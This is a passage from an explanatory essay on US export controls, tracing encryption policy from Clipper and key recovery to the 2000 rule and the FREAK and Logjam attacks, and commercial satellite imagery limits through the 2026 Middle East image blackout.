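Storing a spare key with a third party in this way is called key escrow. The administration later preferred the term "key recovery", partly because "escrow" had gained a bad reputation.

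Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered in 1994 that a determined user could avoid the chip's key escrow. A receiving chip would not work until it had checked the block of data, but the check was only 16 bits long. A random block therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a computer could keep generating blocks until one did. This took less than an hour on average, which was too slow for most phone calls, but it gave the user strong encryption and left police who followed the procedure with a useless key.

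Lack of demand hurt Clipper more than the flaw Blaze found. Federal agencies adopted it in 1994 for sensitive but unclassified calls, but hardly anyone else bought it. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. In 1994, 1995 and 1996, the administration proposed new versions that let private companies hold the keys. Opponents nicknamed these Clipper II and Clipper III.

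Opponents argued that escrow would not work against its intended targets, because a drug cartel could write its own encryption or buy it abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, officials answered that even cartels deal with banks and airlines, whose systems would have recoverable keys, and that criminals had kept using telephones for decades although police could tap them. This was a fair point about the many criminals who are careless, but it did not address a separate objection from a group of leading cryptographers, who warned that key recovery "introduces a new and vulnerable path" to everyone's data. A thief who got the stored keys could read the messages of people who had never been suspected of a crime.

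### PGP and the printed book

Export controls were harder to enforce against Philip Zimmermann than against a software company because he gave his program away. In 1991 Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email with 128-bit keys. Copies soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and the government dropped the case in early 1996 without giving a reason.

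Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. It used a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. Officials did not try to stop publication, since they had never claimed that printed code fell outside the First Amendment's protection. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book ended the prosecution, but their only evidence is the timing.

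The book became a legal way to export the code. Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced in March 1998 that a Swiss firm had built its own version from the printed code without American technical help. A Dutch company sold it under the PGP name. EFF used the same method when it published the design of its DES machine only on paper.

### The 1996 report and the key-recovery bargain

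Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the whole policy. The Council's committee concluded that the country would gain more than it lost from wider use of encryption. Many opponents of the controls had expected the committee to side with the government, because thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances and its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan.

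The committee advised relaxing export controls in stages rather than abolishing them, starting by making DES products easy to export, and it advised testing escrow before promoting it. It thought that wide private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, and that policy could affect only how fast and how smoothly it came. The National Research Council reported that the committee members with security clearances thought the public could debate the subject reasonably without classified facts. This weakened officials' common argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew.

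In October 1996 Vice President Gore announced that the administration would let companies export encryption of any strength if it had key recovery. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they promised to develop a recovery system by then. The Commerce Department renewed this permission every six months and could withhold it from a firm that fell behind. An order in November moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. Some of the State Department's licensing staff moved too, which made companies doubt that much would change.

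Some firms accepted the bargain and formed a Key Recovery Alliance, but the arrangement soon broke down. In September 1997 Freeh told a Senate committee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold inside the United States. Gore had to explain that this was the FBI's view and not a change in administration policy. By early 1998 the commerce secretary, William Daley, was saying that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

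In September 1998, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* dropped the recovery requirement for 56-bit products, two months after EFF, a small charity, had shown that it could break them. In January 1999, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another 56-bit DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys. Longer keys added almost nothing to the cost of building or running a product, so customers had little reason to accept shorter ones.

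### The Wassenaar change of 1998

American officials still hoped to bring other countries up to their own level of control. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, members could allow exports of mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the members replaced this exemption with a 64-bit limit and removed controls on all encryption products with keys of 56 bits or less. In its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration described the change as closing a loophole.

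But each Wassenaar member decides how to apply the common list, and the tightening did not last. In January 1999 France, long one of the strictest countries, let its residents use 128-bit encryption and dropped compulsory escrow. Diffie and Landau attribute much of the European shift to anger over ECHELON, an interception network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries that many Europeans believed was used to steal commercial secrets. The European Parliament report they cite dates from April 1999, three months after France's reversal, so French policy must have had other causes too.

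### The announcement of September 1999 and the rule of January 2000

In July 1999 Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about the dangers of encryption, as McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, noted. On 16 September she stood with the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, and other officials at the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) to present a policy that dropped key length as the test for export. The detailed rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Its text, which appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* (2000), set these terms:

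- **Technical review.** An exporter submitted each new product to the government before selling it. If 30 days passed without a reply, the exporter could start selling to private customers, although officials could stop the clock by asking for more information.
- **Customers.** Private buyers could have any product that had passed review. Foreign governments could buy "retail" products, meaning those sold widely and in volume that needed little support from the maker. For anything else they needed a licence.
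- **Reporting.** Companies had to report many sales of products above 64 bits afterwards. They did not have to report retail sales to individuals or free downloads.
- **Source code.** A programmer could publish source code on the Internet without review if nobody owed a royalty for commercial use of it. The programmer had only to send the government the web address, or a copy, by the time of publication.
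- **Barred countries.** The bans on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place.

Reviews often took two months or more, according to *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. Even so, the rule freed many products for export. From January through September 2000, companies requested 680 reviews covering 1,077 strong encryption products, and officials classed 65% of the products as retail. Over the whole fiscal year, officials approved 842 licence applications and refused 9.

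### The court cases and the argument that code is speech

Three men sued over the right to publish encryption code. They argued that source code is a language programmers use to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, a form of censorship that the First Amendment almost always forbids. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did. Because source code can be automatically translated into a form that a computer can run, the government considered exporting it much like exporting a machine.

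The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography textbook but refused a licence for a diskette containing the same programs. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case, reasoning that officials were restricting the diskette because it made encryption easier to use, not because of the ideas on it. The judge also declined to second-guess the president on foreign policy. After the rules moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back, and it was still unresolved when the policy changed.

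Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he sued over the export licensing rules that covered Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. In 1997 the judge also ruled against the Commerce Department's version of the system. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed on 6 May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as national security, had no firm deadline for deciding, and never had to defend a refusal before a judge. The dissenting judge argued that most people use encryption code to protect their messages and very few use it to express anything.

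That victory did not become binding precedent, because on 30 September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. After the new rule came out, the case returned to the original panel, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post Snuffle on the web.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on a website, lost his case in 1998. He won an appeal in April 2000, when the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court added that national security might still outweigh that protection in a particular case. Neither appeals court gave encryption code complete immunity from regulation.

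The Ninth Circuit ruled only four months before the September announcement. *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1999) explains that the judges struck down the whole encryption rule because they could not separate the part about source code from the rest. The government could therefore have lost the entire system of encryption controls if the Supreme Court had ruled against it, and Diffie and Landau believe officials were delighted to avoid that risk. The lawsuits probably explain the lenient treatment of published code better than they explain the end of limits on key length. Complaints from companies and privacy groups also contributed to the exemption for published code, which was missing from an earlier draft of the rule.

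### Foreign products, lost sales and Congress

The industry's most common argument against the limits was that foreigners could already get strong encryption outside the United States. A 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security firm, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, of which at least 167 used strong encryption.

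These counts overstated the competition, at least in the middle of the decade. The National Research Council found that the first firm had brochures for every product but physical copies of fewer than a tenth. Several brochures described dangerous designs, such as one-character keys, although the Council doubted that specialised American products were any better. A government study in 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their word processor or browser, so American companies still largely decided what ordinary users abroad had, even though a determined buyer could evade the American limits from the start.

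By 2000 foreign competition was a more serious constraint. In June the European Union decided to end encryption controls among its members and close trading partners. The Clinton administration matched the change within weeks, although officials had said that foreign decisions would not drive American policy. From October, American firms could ship encryption products to 23 countries as soon as they notified the government.

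The estimates of lost sales are much weaker evidence. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. Besides lost sales of encryption, the forecast included slower growth in industries that depended on it and savings that companies would fail to make online. The National Research Council had already warned that such figures varied greatly with the definition of the affected market, which could plausibly cover only security products, worth several hundred million dollars a year, or every computer product that might contain encryption. In its chapter on policy options, the council also cautioned that ending American controls would not ensure sales abroad.

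Whatever the true loss, the companies had persuaded much of Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill of 1999 would have freed most encryption exports by law, and it had 258 sponsors in the House, 40 more than a majority. Five committees approved the bill, but two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, rewrote it to keep strict controls, so it was uncertain which version would reach a vote. The sponsors were also short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. While the bill awaited a floor vote, the administration announced that it would relax the rules itself. Acting by regulation let the administration keep the power to tighten the rules again, which the bill would have taken away.

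Electronic commerce had meanwhile made it hard to keep the older exceptions narrow. Officials had always let banks have strong encryption, and by the end of 1998 they had made similar exceptions for insurers, hospitals, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Once shops were taking card numbers over the Internet, it made little sense to protect the bank's end of a payment and leave the customer's exposed. Free software was also hard to control. If programmers in several countries wrote an operating system together, a foreign member could add the encryption after the code had left the United States, and there was no manufacturer to hold responsible.

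Diffie and Landau also cite two motives inside the government. The Pentagon wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into their main products until they could export it. Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. Both motives are plausible, though the evidence for the second is circumstantial. The growth of online business was probably the main reason the limits became untenable, and the SAFE bill is the best explanation for why officials gave way in September 1999 rather than a year or two later.

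### What the police and intelligence agencies received

The new rule protected the NSA's interests better than critics' celebrations suggested. One purpose of export licensing had always been to show the government how commercial products worked, and the technical review preserved that. The rule also kept equipment for large communications networks out of the retail category and required licences for many sales to foreign governments. National communications systems were the agency's main targets, so Diffie and Landau call the result "a clever compromise" between business and intelligence. *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* reports that the NSA approved the changes even though everyone understood that some traffic would become unreadable.

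The FBI did less well. Days after the announcement, President Clinton sent Congress a bill that would have provided $80 million over four years for a technical centre to help police deal with encryption. The bill would also have let prosecutors keep their decryption methods secret in court, but no member introduced it in that Congress. A 1994 law already required telephone companies to make their networks tappable, but it did not require them to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves.

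The administration's rhetoric may have contributed to this split. Most American interception targets foreign governments, some of them friendly. Officials could hardly discuss that in public, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Over time their proposals came to suit police with a court order for one suspect rather than an agency that sifts traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau think the NSA then lost interest in defending the proposals.

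### How far the officials' fears came true

The officials' case was stronger than their statements about Cray computers. They said they had stopped criminals and terrorists by intercepting messages, and that strong encryption would have made this much harder. Senior intelligence officials also told the National Research Council that they expected to lose access to messages eventually and were trying to delay that loss. The controls had some success in doing so. The Council judged that the controls had appreciably slowed the spread of encryption abroad, although it noted that few Americans encrypted their messages either, even though the law did not limit this.

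The first severe test of the relaxed rules came on 11 September 2001. Investigators found no evidence that encryption had helped the hijackers escape detection. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau argue that intelligence agencies often learn more from who contacts whom, and from where, than from what people say. They cite al-Qaeda members whom investigators caught by tracing mobile phones.

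Police did eventually face the problem Freeh had described. Federal court statistics on wiretaps recorded no case before 2012 in which encryption kept investigators from the content. Within a few years, popular phones and messaging apps encrypted data by default, and in 2016 the Justice Department went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The officials were right that strong encryption would deprive them of evidence, but this happened more than a decade after they had lost the argument. Nobody can say how many crimes or attacks encryption has allowed, because the agencies don't know what was in the messages they couldn't read.

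### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

The restriction also left a danger behind. The 1992 terms limited both secret keys and the public keys that programs use to exchange them, capping the public keys at 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than secret keys to be equally strong, because an attacker can break them with mathematical shortcuts such as factoring a large number into primes. In 1999 a team led by Herman te Riele in Amsterdam factored a 512-bit number with about 300 ordinary computers and a Cray. Schneier estimated that this took a fiftieth of the effort needed to break DES.

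Companies no longer needed these export-grade ciphers after January 2000, but many left the code in place so their software would still work with older products. In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could make both use a 512-bit export key, even though each supported far stronger ones. The attacker could then break that key in hours on rented computers. Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys. Because many websites used the same few prime numbers, an attacker could do most of the calculation once and reuse it against all of them.

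Browser makers and website operators then removed the old ciphers. For 15 years after the limits ended, those ciphers had continued to endanger users in the United States and abroad, including people who had never bought an export product.

### The controls that remain

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, but makers of ordinary consumer products can now mostly classify their products without waiting for a government review, and programmers can publish source code for standard ciphers without notifying anyone. The Commerce Department still reviews more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, and requires licences for some sales to foreign governments and for most exports to embargoed countries. Encryption designed for military use remains on the Munitions List. Congress never passed the SAFE bill or a similar law, so the executive branch can still change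 these rules on its own.

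## Satellite imagery: resolution limits loosened in steps since the 1980s

The United States could give up control of commercial imagery more slowly than control of encryption because an imaging satellite costs millions of dollars, needs a rocket and can be refused a licence before launch, whereas a cipher can be copied for free. It mostly relaxed its limits when other countries had comparable satellites. In the late 1970s, it limited American civil satellites to a resolution of 10 metres. By August 2023, an American company was offering radar images at 16 centimetres. In 2026, however, two of the biggest American suppliers withheld many of their pictures of the Middle East from the public without a formal government order.

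### What each resolution shows

Resolution is the width of the ground that one pixel covers. Halving it puts four times as many pixels on the same object, because each pixel covers half the length and half the width. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, so at a resolution of *r* metres it fills about 8.1 ÷ *r*² pixels.

| Resolution | Pixels on a car | What an analyst can typically recognise |
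|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.08 | Runways, harbours and large buildings, but no vehicles |
| 1 m | 8 | Vehicles, types of railway wagon, the general type of a large fighter aircraft |
| 50 cm | 32 | A saloon car as against an estate car, different models of helicopter |
| 25 cm | 130 | Fittings on a fighter aircraft, single railway sleepers |

The last column roughly follows the scale American intelligence analysts use to grade images. Haze, shadow and poor contrast can make a sharp image less useful than the table suggests. Even at 25 centimetres, a person seen from above fills only two or three pixels, so none of these images can show a face.

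Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite sends out its own microwaves and records the echoes, so it also works at night and through cloud, when armed forces could once expect to move unseen. Its sharpness has a different source too. An optical camera needs a bigger telescope or a lower orbit to see finer detail. A radar can separate two objects at slightly different distances if their echoes don't overlap, and that depends on the range of frequencies in each pulse, called the bandwidth, *B*:

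resolution along the beam = *c* ÷ 2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light.

A radar bandwidth of 300 megahertz gives a resolution of 0.5 metres, and 600 megahertz gives 0.25 metres. A limit written for cameras would not have suited these systems, so American officials set a separate one for radar. The Defense Department insisted on capping the sharpness of radar images sold to anyone but the US government because it feared the images would reveal secrets about military bases, according to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*.

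### The 10-metre ceiling and its foreign competitors

The first American civil imaging satellite, Landsat 1, went into orbit in 1972 with a resolution of about 80 metres. American spy satellites could already photograph objects less than a metre across. The Carter administration barred civil satellite images sharper than 10 metres. This limit had little effect on civilians at first, since even the improved Landsat of 1982 had a resolution of only 30 metres.

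In February 1986 France launched SPOT 1, a civil satellite whose 10-metre black-and-white images matched the American limit. A French company sold the images around the world. That spring, news organisations used SPOT and Landsat pictures to show the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl. In 1987 a Soviet agency, Soyuzkarta, began selling 5-metre photographs for hard currency. The Reagan administration dropped the 10-metre limit in January 1988, by which time it could no longer keep sharper pictures off the market. By 1992 Russian sellers were offering 2-metre images.

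Removing the ceiling did not create an American industry, and there were no private imaging satellites when the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act passed in October 1992. A 1984 law had let private firms apply for licences but also required them to offer their basic data to every customer on the same terms, which discouraged investors. The 1992 act freed private operators from most of that duty and confirmed the Commerce Department as their licensing authority. They must still offer any government the images they take of its own territory.

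### The bargain of 1994

In 1993 Lockheed applied to sell images with 1-metre resolution, which until then had come largely from spy satellites. The risk was that a hostile army could buy pictures of American bases and troop positions. The case for allowing sales was that foreign firms were likely to sell such pictures eventually and that American satellite builders were short of work after the Cold War.

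In March 1994, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 23 (PDD-23), which let American companies sell sharp satellite images to customers at home and abroad. In return, the companies accepted shutter control, which let the government order them to temporarily stop collecting or selling images of an area when national security, international obligations or foreign policy might be at risk. They also had to keep records of what their satellites had photographed and show those records to the government on request.

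The government thus replaced a permanent limit on everyone's images with a power to impose temporary ones. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) points out that an order under this power would go to a satellite company and not to a newspaper, so it would largely escape a First Amendment challenge like those programmers brought against the encryption rules. No court has tested this, because the government has never formally used the power.

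### From 1 metre to 30 centimetres

Space Imaging's Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with 1-metre resolution, reached orbit in September 1999, the same year communications satellites went back under munitions controls. In late 2000, NOAA, the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, approved satellites with half-metre resolution, but operators had to wait 24 hours before releasing their sharpest images. In a June 2020 speech to NOAA's advisory committee on the industry, Kevin O'Connell, then head of the department's Office of Space Commerce, called this rule one of several "forced constructs" that made sense as tactics but had consequences for the industry that nobody had thought through (*O'Connell Remarks at June 2020 ACCRES Meeting*, O'Connell, 2020).

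The limit for commercial sales then became half a metre. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take images at 41 centimetres, but its owner had to coarsen them to 50 for everyone except the US government and approved partners. Civilian users got a degraded version, much as they had with GPS under Selective Availability. This restriction was harder to get round, because the company removed the detail before delivery and customers had no separate measurement to restore it from.

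Foreign competition caught up again. Half-metre images from France's Pléiades satellites were on sale by 2012, so adversaries of the United States could buy images abroad that were as sharp as the American cap allowed. In June 2014 the Commerce Department let DigitalGlobe, the largest American operator, sell 40-centimetre images immediately and 25-centimetre images once its next satellite had been working for six months. That satellite, WorldView-3, had a resolution of 31 centimetres, and the public could buy its sharpest images from February 2015.

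### Why officials stopped regulating by danger

The regulators still placed other limits on each satellite, usually in private negotiations with the company and other agencies. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule that replaced this system, says that the old approach worked while the American industry was small and had few rivals. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, but other countries had launched or planned more than 250 systems, and more than 40 of those countries had their own imaging satellites.

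Radar was the clearest example, because American licences allowed images no finer than 0.5 metres while foreign firms were selling them at 0.24 metres. NOAA reasoned that American companies could never do better than match their foreign competitors if the United States loosened its limits only after finer foreign images reached the market. In the rule, NOAA also acknowledged that strict limits may have helped create the foreign competition, since some operators set up overseas to avoid them.

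The first draft of the new rule, in 2019, would have sorted satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by their technical abilities. Companies objected that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and that conditions written into regulations would tend to become permanent. NOAA then decided to sort satellites by whether anybody else was already selling comparable data instead of by risk, as its advisory committee and several companies had suggested.

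### The three tiers

| Tier | Who else supplies comparable data | Conditions on the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside American licensing, usually foreign | The minimum that the law requires; no shutter control |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | The same minimum, plus shutter control and limits on close-up pictures of other spacecraft |
| 3 | Nobody | As in Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that satellite |

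How strict a licence is therefore depends on whether the same imagery is available from foreign sources. Shutter control starts at Tier 2 because the US government can take an image off the market everywhere with one order if only American companies have it.

Data count as available if a private buyer can get them "readily and consistently", and free images from a foreign government qualify. Officials compare sharpness, the number of images and how often a satellite returns to the same place, among other things. They judge a satellite by what it can do, regardless of the owner's plans, so a firm with a 1-metre camera cannot get easier terms by promising to sell only 5-metre images.

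Satellites can move only to a less regulated tier. If a foreign competitor appears, a Tier 2 satellite can drop to Tier 1, where shutter control doesn't apply. If that competitor later goes bankrupt, the satellite stays in Tier 1, even though an order to stop selling images would now be effective. The rule gives companies certainty but sacrifices some security.

NOAA compares data by asking whether one product could substitute for another in the market. An army might care about a difference that most customers would ignore, such as receiving the data a few hours sooner, so the rule lets a senior official at the Defense or State Department object to a satellite's tier on security grounds. But the Commerce Department cannot refuse a licence because a satellite is too capable, and it cannot add conditions of its own after issuing one.

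The temporary conditions in Tier 3 are the most original part. They normally last one year after a satellite starts operating. The department that requested them can get two one-year extensions if it proves they are still needed. After the third year, only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state can ask for more time, and neither can delegate the request. The conditions are meant to give the armed forces time to learn to hide from, or otherwise cope with, a new kind of image before foreign companies start selling it.

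A Tier 3 condition lapses unless the Pentagon shows that it is not ready for the condition to end, whereas the deliberate error in the civil GPS signal stayed on until the Pentagon said it was ready to turn it off. Conditions that lapse by default could also be a model for licensing AI.

### The removal of 39 conditions in 2023

The first set of temporary conditions reached the three-year limit on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. It lifted every temporary condition on X-band radar, the type most commercial radar firms use. For some other kinds of imaging, it reduced the restricted area to less than 1% of the Earth's surface.

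Umbra, a California radar company, announced on 7 August that it would sell images at 16 centimetres. The old conditions had stopped it from selling anything finer than 25 centimetres to private customers. Its chief operating officer told Breaking Defense that the conditions were also awkward to follow, because the sharpness of a radar image varies with the angle of view. Some images came out slightly finer than 25 centimetres by accident, and the company had to keep that data separate from what it could sell.

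The deadline worked in most cases, but SpaceNews reported that a "small number" of conditions survived at the defense secretary's request. NOAA did not say what they were or which companies they bound. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the other 39 lapsed because the armed forces had adapted or because those conditions mattered least.

In early 2023, there were 71 licences in Tier 1, none in Tier 2 and 23 in Tier 3. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024), officials had hoped for many Tier 2 licences, since that tier would cover capabilities that only American firms were selling. The Tier 1 licences, about three-quarters of the American total, carried no duty to obey a shutter-control order.

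### The limit on images of Israel

Israel had its own resolution limit. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 allows American companies to collect or sell satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than images available from commercial sources. For years the Commerce Department set the limit at 2 metres, so a car in Tel Aviv was only two pixels long in images sold by American companies, while their images of Tehran were sharp enough to show cars clearly.

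The Department of Commerce changed the limit in July 2020. Its test was whether a given resolution was "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities from non-U.S. sources" (Department of Commerce, 2020). Officials applied this test in three steps.

1. They looked for foreign satellites that could take images of Israel sharper than 2 metres and found a growing number. Customers could buy the images from foreign operators or from resellers, some of them in the United States.
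2. They examined sample images to check that sellers were advertising the resolution accurately. The sellers were, and the sharpest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres.
3. They considered whether buyers could depend on getting images that sharp. Several sellers offered 0.4-metre images regularly, but very few foreign companies had or would soon have anything finer, so the department set the new limit at 0.4.

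The change let American companies show any object in Israel with 25 times as many pixels, in old images as well as new ones. It came late, because half-metre French images had already been on sale for about eight years. During that time, the American limit restricted American companies but did little to hide Israel. A foreign-availability test opens a market only when officials apply it, and the amendment did not require them to do so on a schedule.

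The test can also never remove the restriction completely. Each new limit matches the best foreign product, so an American company cannot be the first to sell a sharper image of Israel. The 2020 rule abandoned that principle for images of the rest of the world.

### Control by purchase

When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. The Pentagon bought all the satellite's available time over Afghanistan, though it could have ordered the owner to stop taking pictures there. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month and let the deal lapse after two. Critics called this "chequebook shutter control". The deal kept the pictures from newspapers and the Taliban, gave the company no reason to complain, and meant officials did not have to show that any image was dangerous.

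A purchase like that works only when a market has very few sellers. As the number of satellites grew, the government's influence came to depend on being the industry's largest regular customer. In 2010 it promised GeoEye and DigitalGlobe up to $7.3 billion over ten years. When it cut the programme two years later, GeoEye lost much of its expected income and merged with DigitalGlobe. The combined company later became part of Maxar, whose imaging business is now called Vantor. The companies' dependence showed again in 2025, when the White House cut funding for the commercial images bought by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. A House committee voted to restore the funding, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025).

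A customer on this scale can also cut off third parties. The US government buys commercial images and shares many of them with allies through an online service. In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and Ukrainian users lost access to the service. Access returned within days, once Ukraine had accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The government didn't need any power over the satellites to do this, because it was only declining to share images it had bought. Ukraine could still buy images from other suppliers, but its free supply depended on American policy. CJR reports that Vantor and similar firms then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data.

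### The Middle East blackout of 2026

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day. On 6 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. Within days it lengthened the delay to two weeks and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases.

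On 4 April the delay became indefinite. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet told customers the government had asked all suppliers to withhold images of the region. Planet withheld images dating back to 9 March and said it would release images only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet described its March delay as an independent decision. Vantor, which also limited who could buy images of the region, said that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying a policy it had held for years. But Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) cites three people in the industry who said officials had quietly urged firms to limit public access. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company that depends on intelligence contracts can often guess what its customer wants. In 2020, O'Connell told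 the advisory committee that he knew of no American company that had refused to comply when faced with real security concerns.

An informal request suited the government better than an order. Under the 2020 rule, most licences were no longer subject to shutter control, and where it did apply, officials had to limit an order to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A request had no such limits, and officials did not have to defend it in public or in court.

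Planet had reopened its archive of the region by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but American attacks on Iran resumed on 7 July. At the end of November, the company was limiting its Middle East images at Washington's request. Euronews' Hungarian-language report *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) noted that the limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where such images help researchers assess harm to civilians.

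### What the public gained from the images

The first days of the war showed why officials might want fewer satellite images to be public. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied American involvement. Reporters at several news organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the building, and videos to identify it as a Tomahawk, an American missile. A US military investigation later also found the United States responsible, according to news reports cited in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

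On 2 March CNN published images of a still-smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike. Researchers have also used commercial images to find mass graves in Ukraine and internment camps in China, which no independent observer could safely visit.

Reporters can still do such work with a two-week delay, but they can establish less while governments are disputing the facts. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat, an investigative group, told GIJN that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, considers the first one to three days after a strike the most important. An indefinite hold is worse, because reporters cannot know which stories they are missing.

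### How much the images helped attackers

The military case for restriction is also serious. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said in April that Iran had used commercial satellite images to strike American and allied targets, according to Defense One's *US must adjust to Iran's use of commercial satellite photos* (2026). The United States had earlier accused a Chinese company of giving the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, images that helped them target American warships.

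But these accusations mostly concern foreign suppliers. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. News organisations reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China, and it had bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, alleged that Airbus images had probably reached a Chinese firm, MizarVision, before an Iranian attack on a Saudi air base on 27 March. Airbus denied this.

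Recent images matter most for targets that move. An attacker can aim at a hangar using a year-old image, but needs a recent one to know whether aircraft are beside it. Recent images also show whether a first strike succeeded and whether a second is worthwhile. A delay of days or weeks removes most of this value while leaving the historical record intact. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the two-week delay for that reason but thought the indefinite hold added no further security. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

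Lair's distinction is persuasive but has a weakness, because pictures of damage can help an enemy improve its methods even weeks later by showing which weapons got through and which defences failed. That could justify a longer delay for images of American bases, but it cannot easily justify withholding pictures of a bombed school in Iran, which the Iranian government can inspect on foot.

### Images from elsewhere

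Reporters soon turned to other sources, buying pictures from Airbus and from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and using free images from Copernicus, the European Union's observation programme. Copernicus's best optical images have a resolution of only 10 metres, the old American limit, but that was enough to find a suspected oil slick near Iran's main export terminal.

The Washington Post also used satellite images of strikes on American bases that Iranian media had published. It checked 109 of the 128 images against Copernicus images, as Kelevitch (2026) describes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. It also searched older Planet images. The newspaper counted damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The American blackout slowed the newspaper down and made its findings less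 precise, but it did not keep the damage secret.

This fits the reasoning behind the 2020 rule, but the rule's assumption that Washington had no influence over foreign sources was too simple. In May, American officials asked the European Union to delay releasing Copernicus images of the Gulf. The EU agreed in July to hold them for 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* (2026). Allies may cooperate even though American law does not bind them, but China has no reason to.

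The blackout has also given other governments a reason to depend less on American images. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in August with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. Kelevitch doubts that this amounts to independence. The Emirati satellites come from a partnership with a Finnish company, and Pakistan launches its satellites from China, so the Gulf states have partly replaced one foreign supplier with another.

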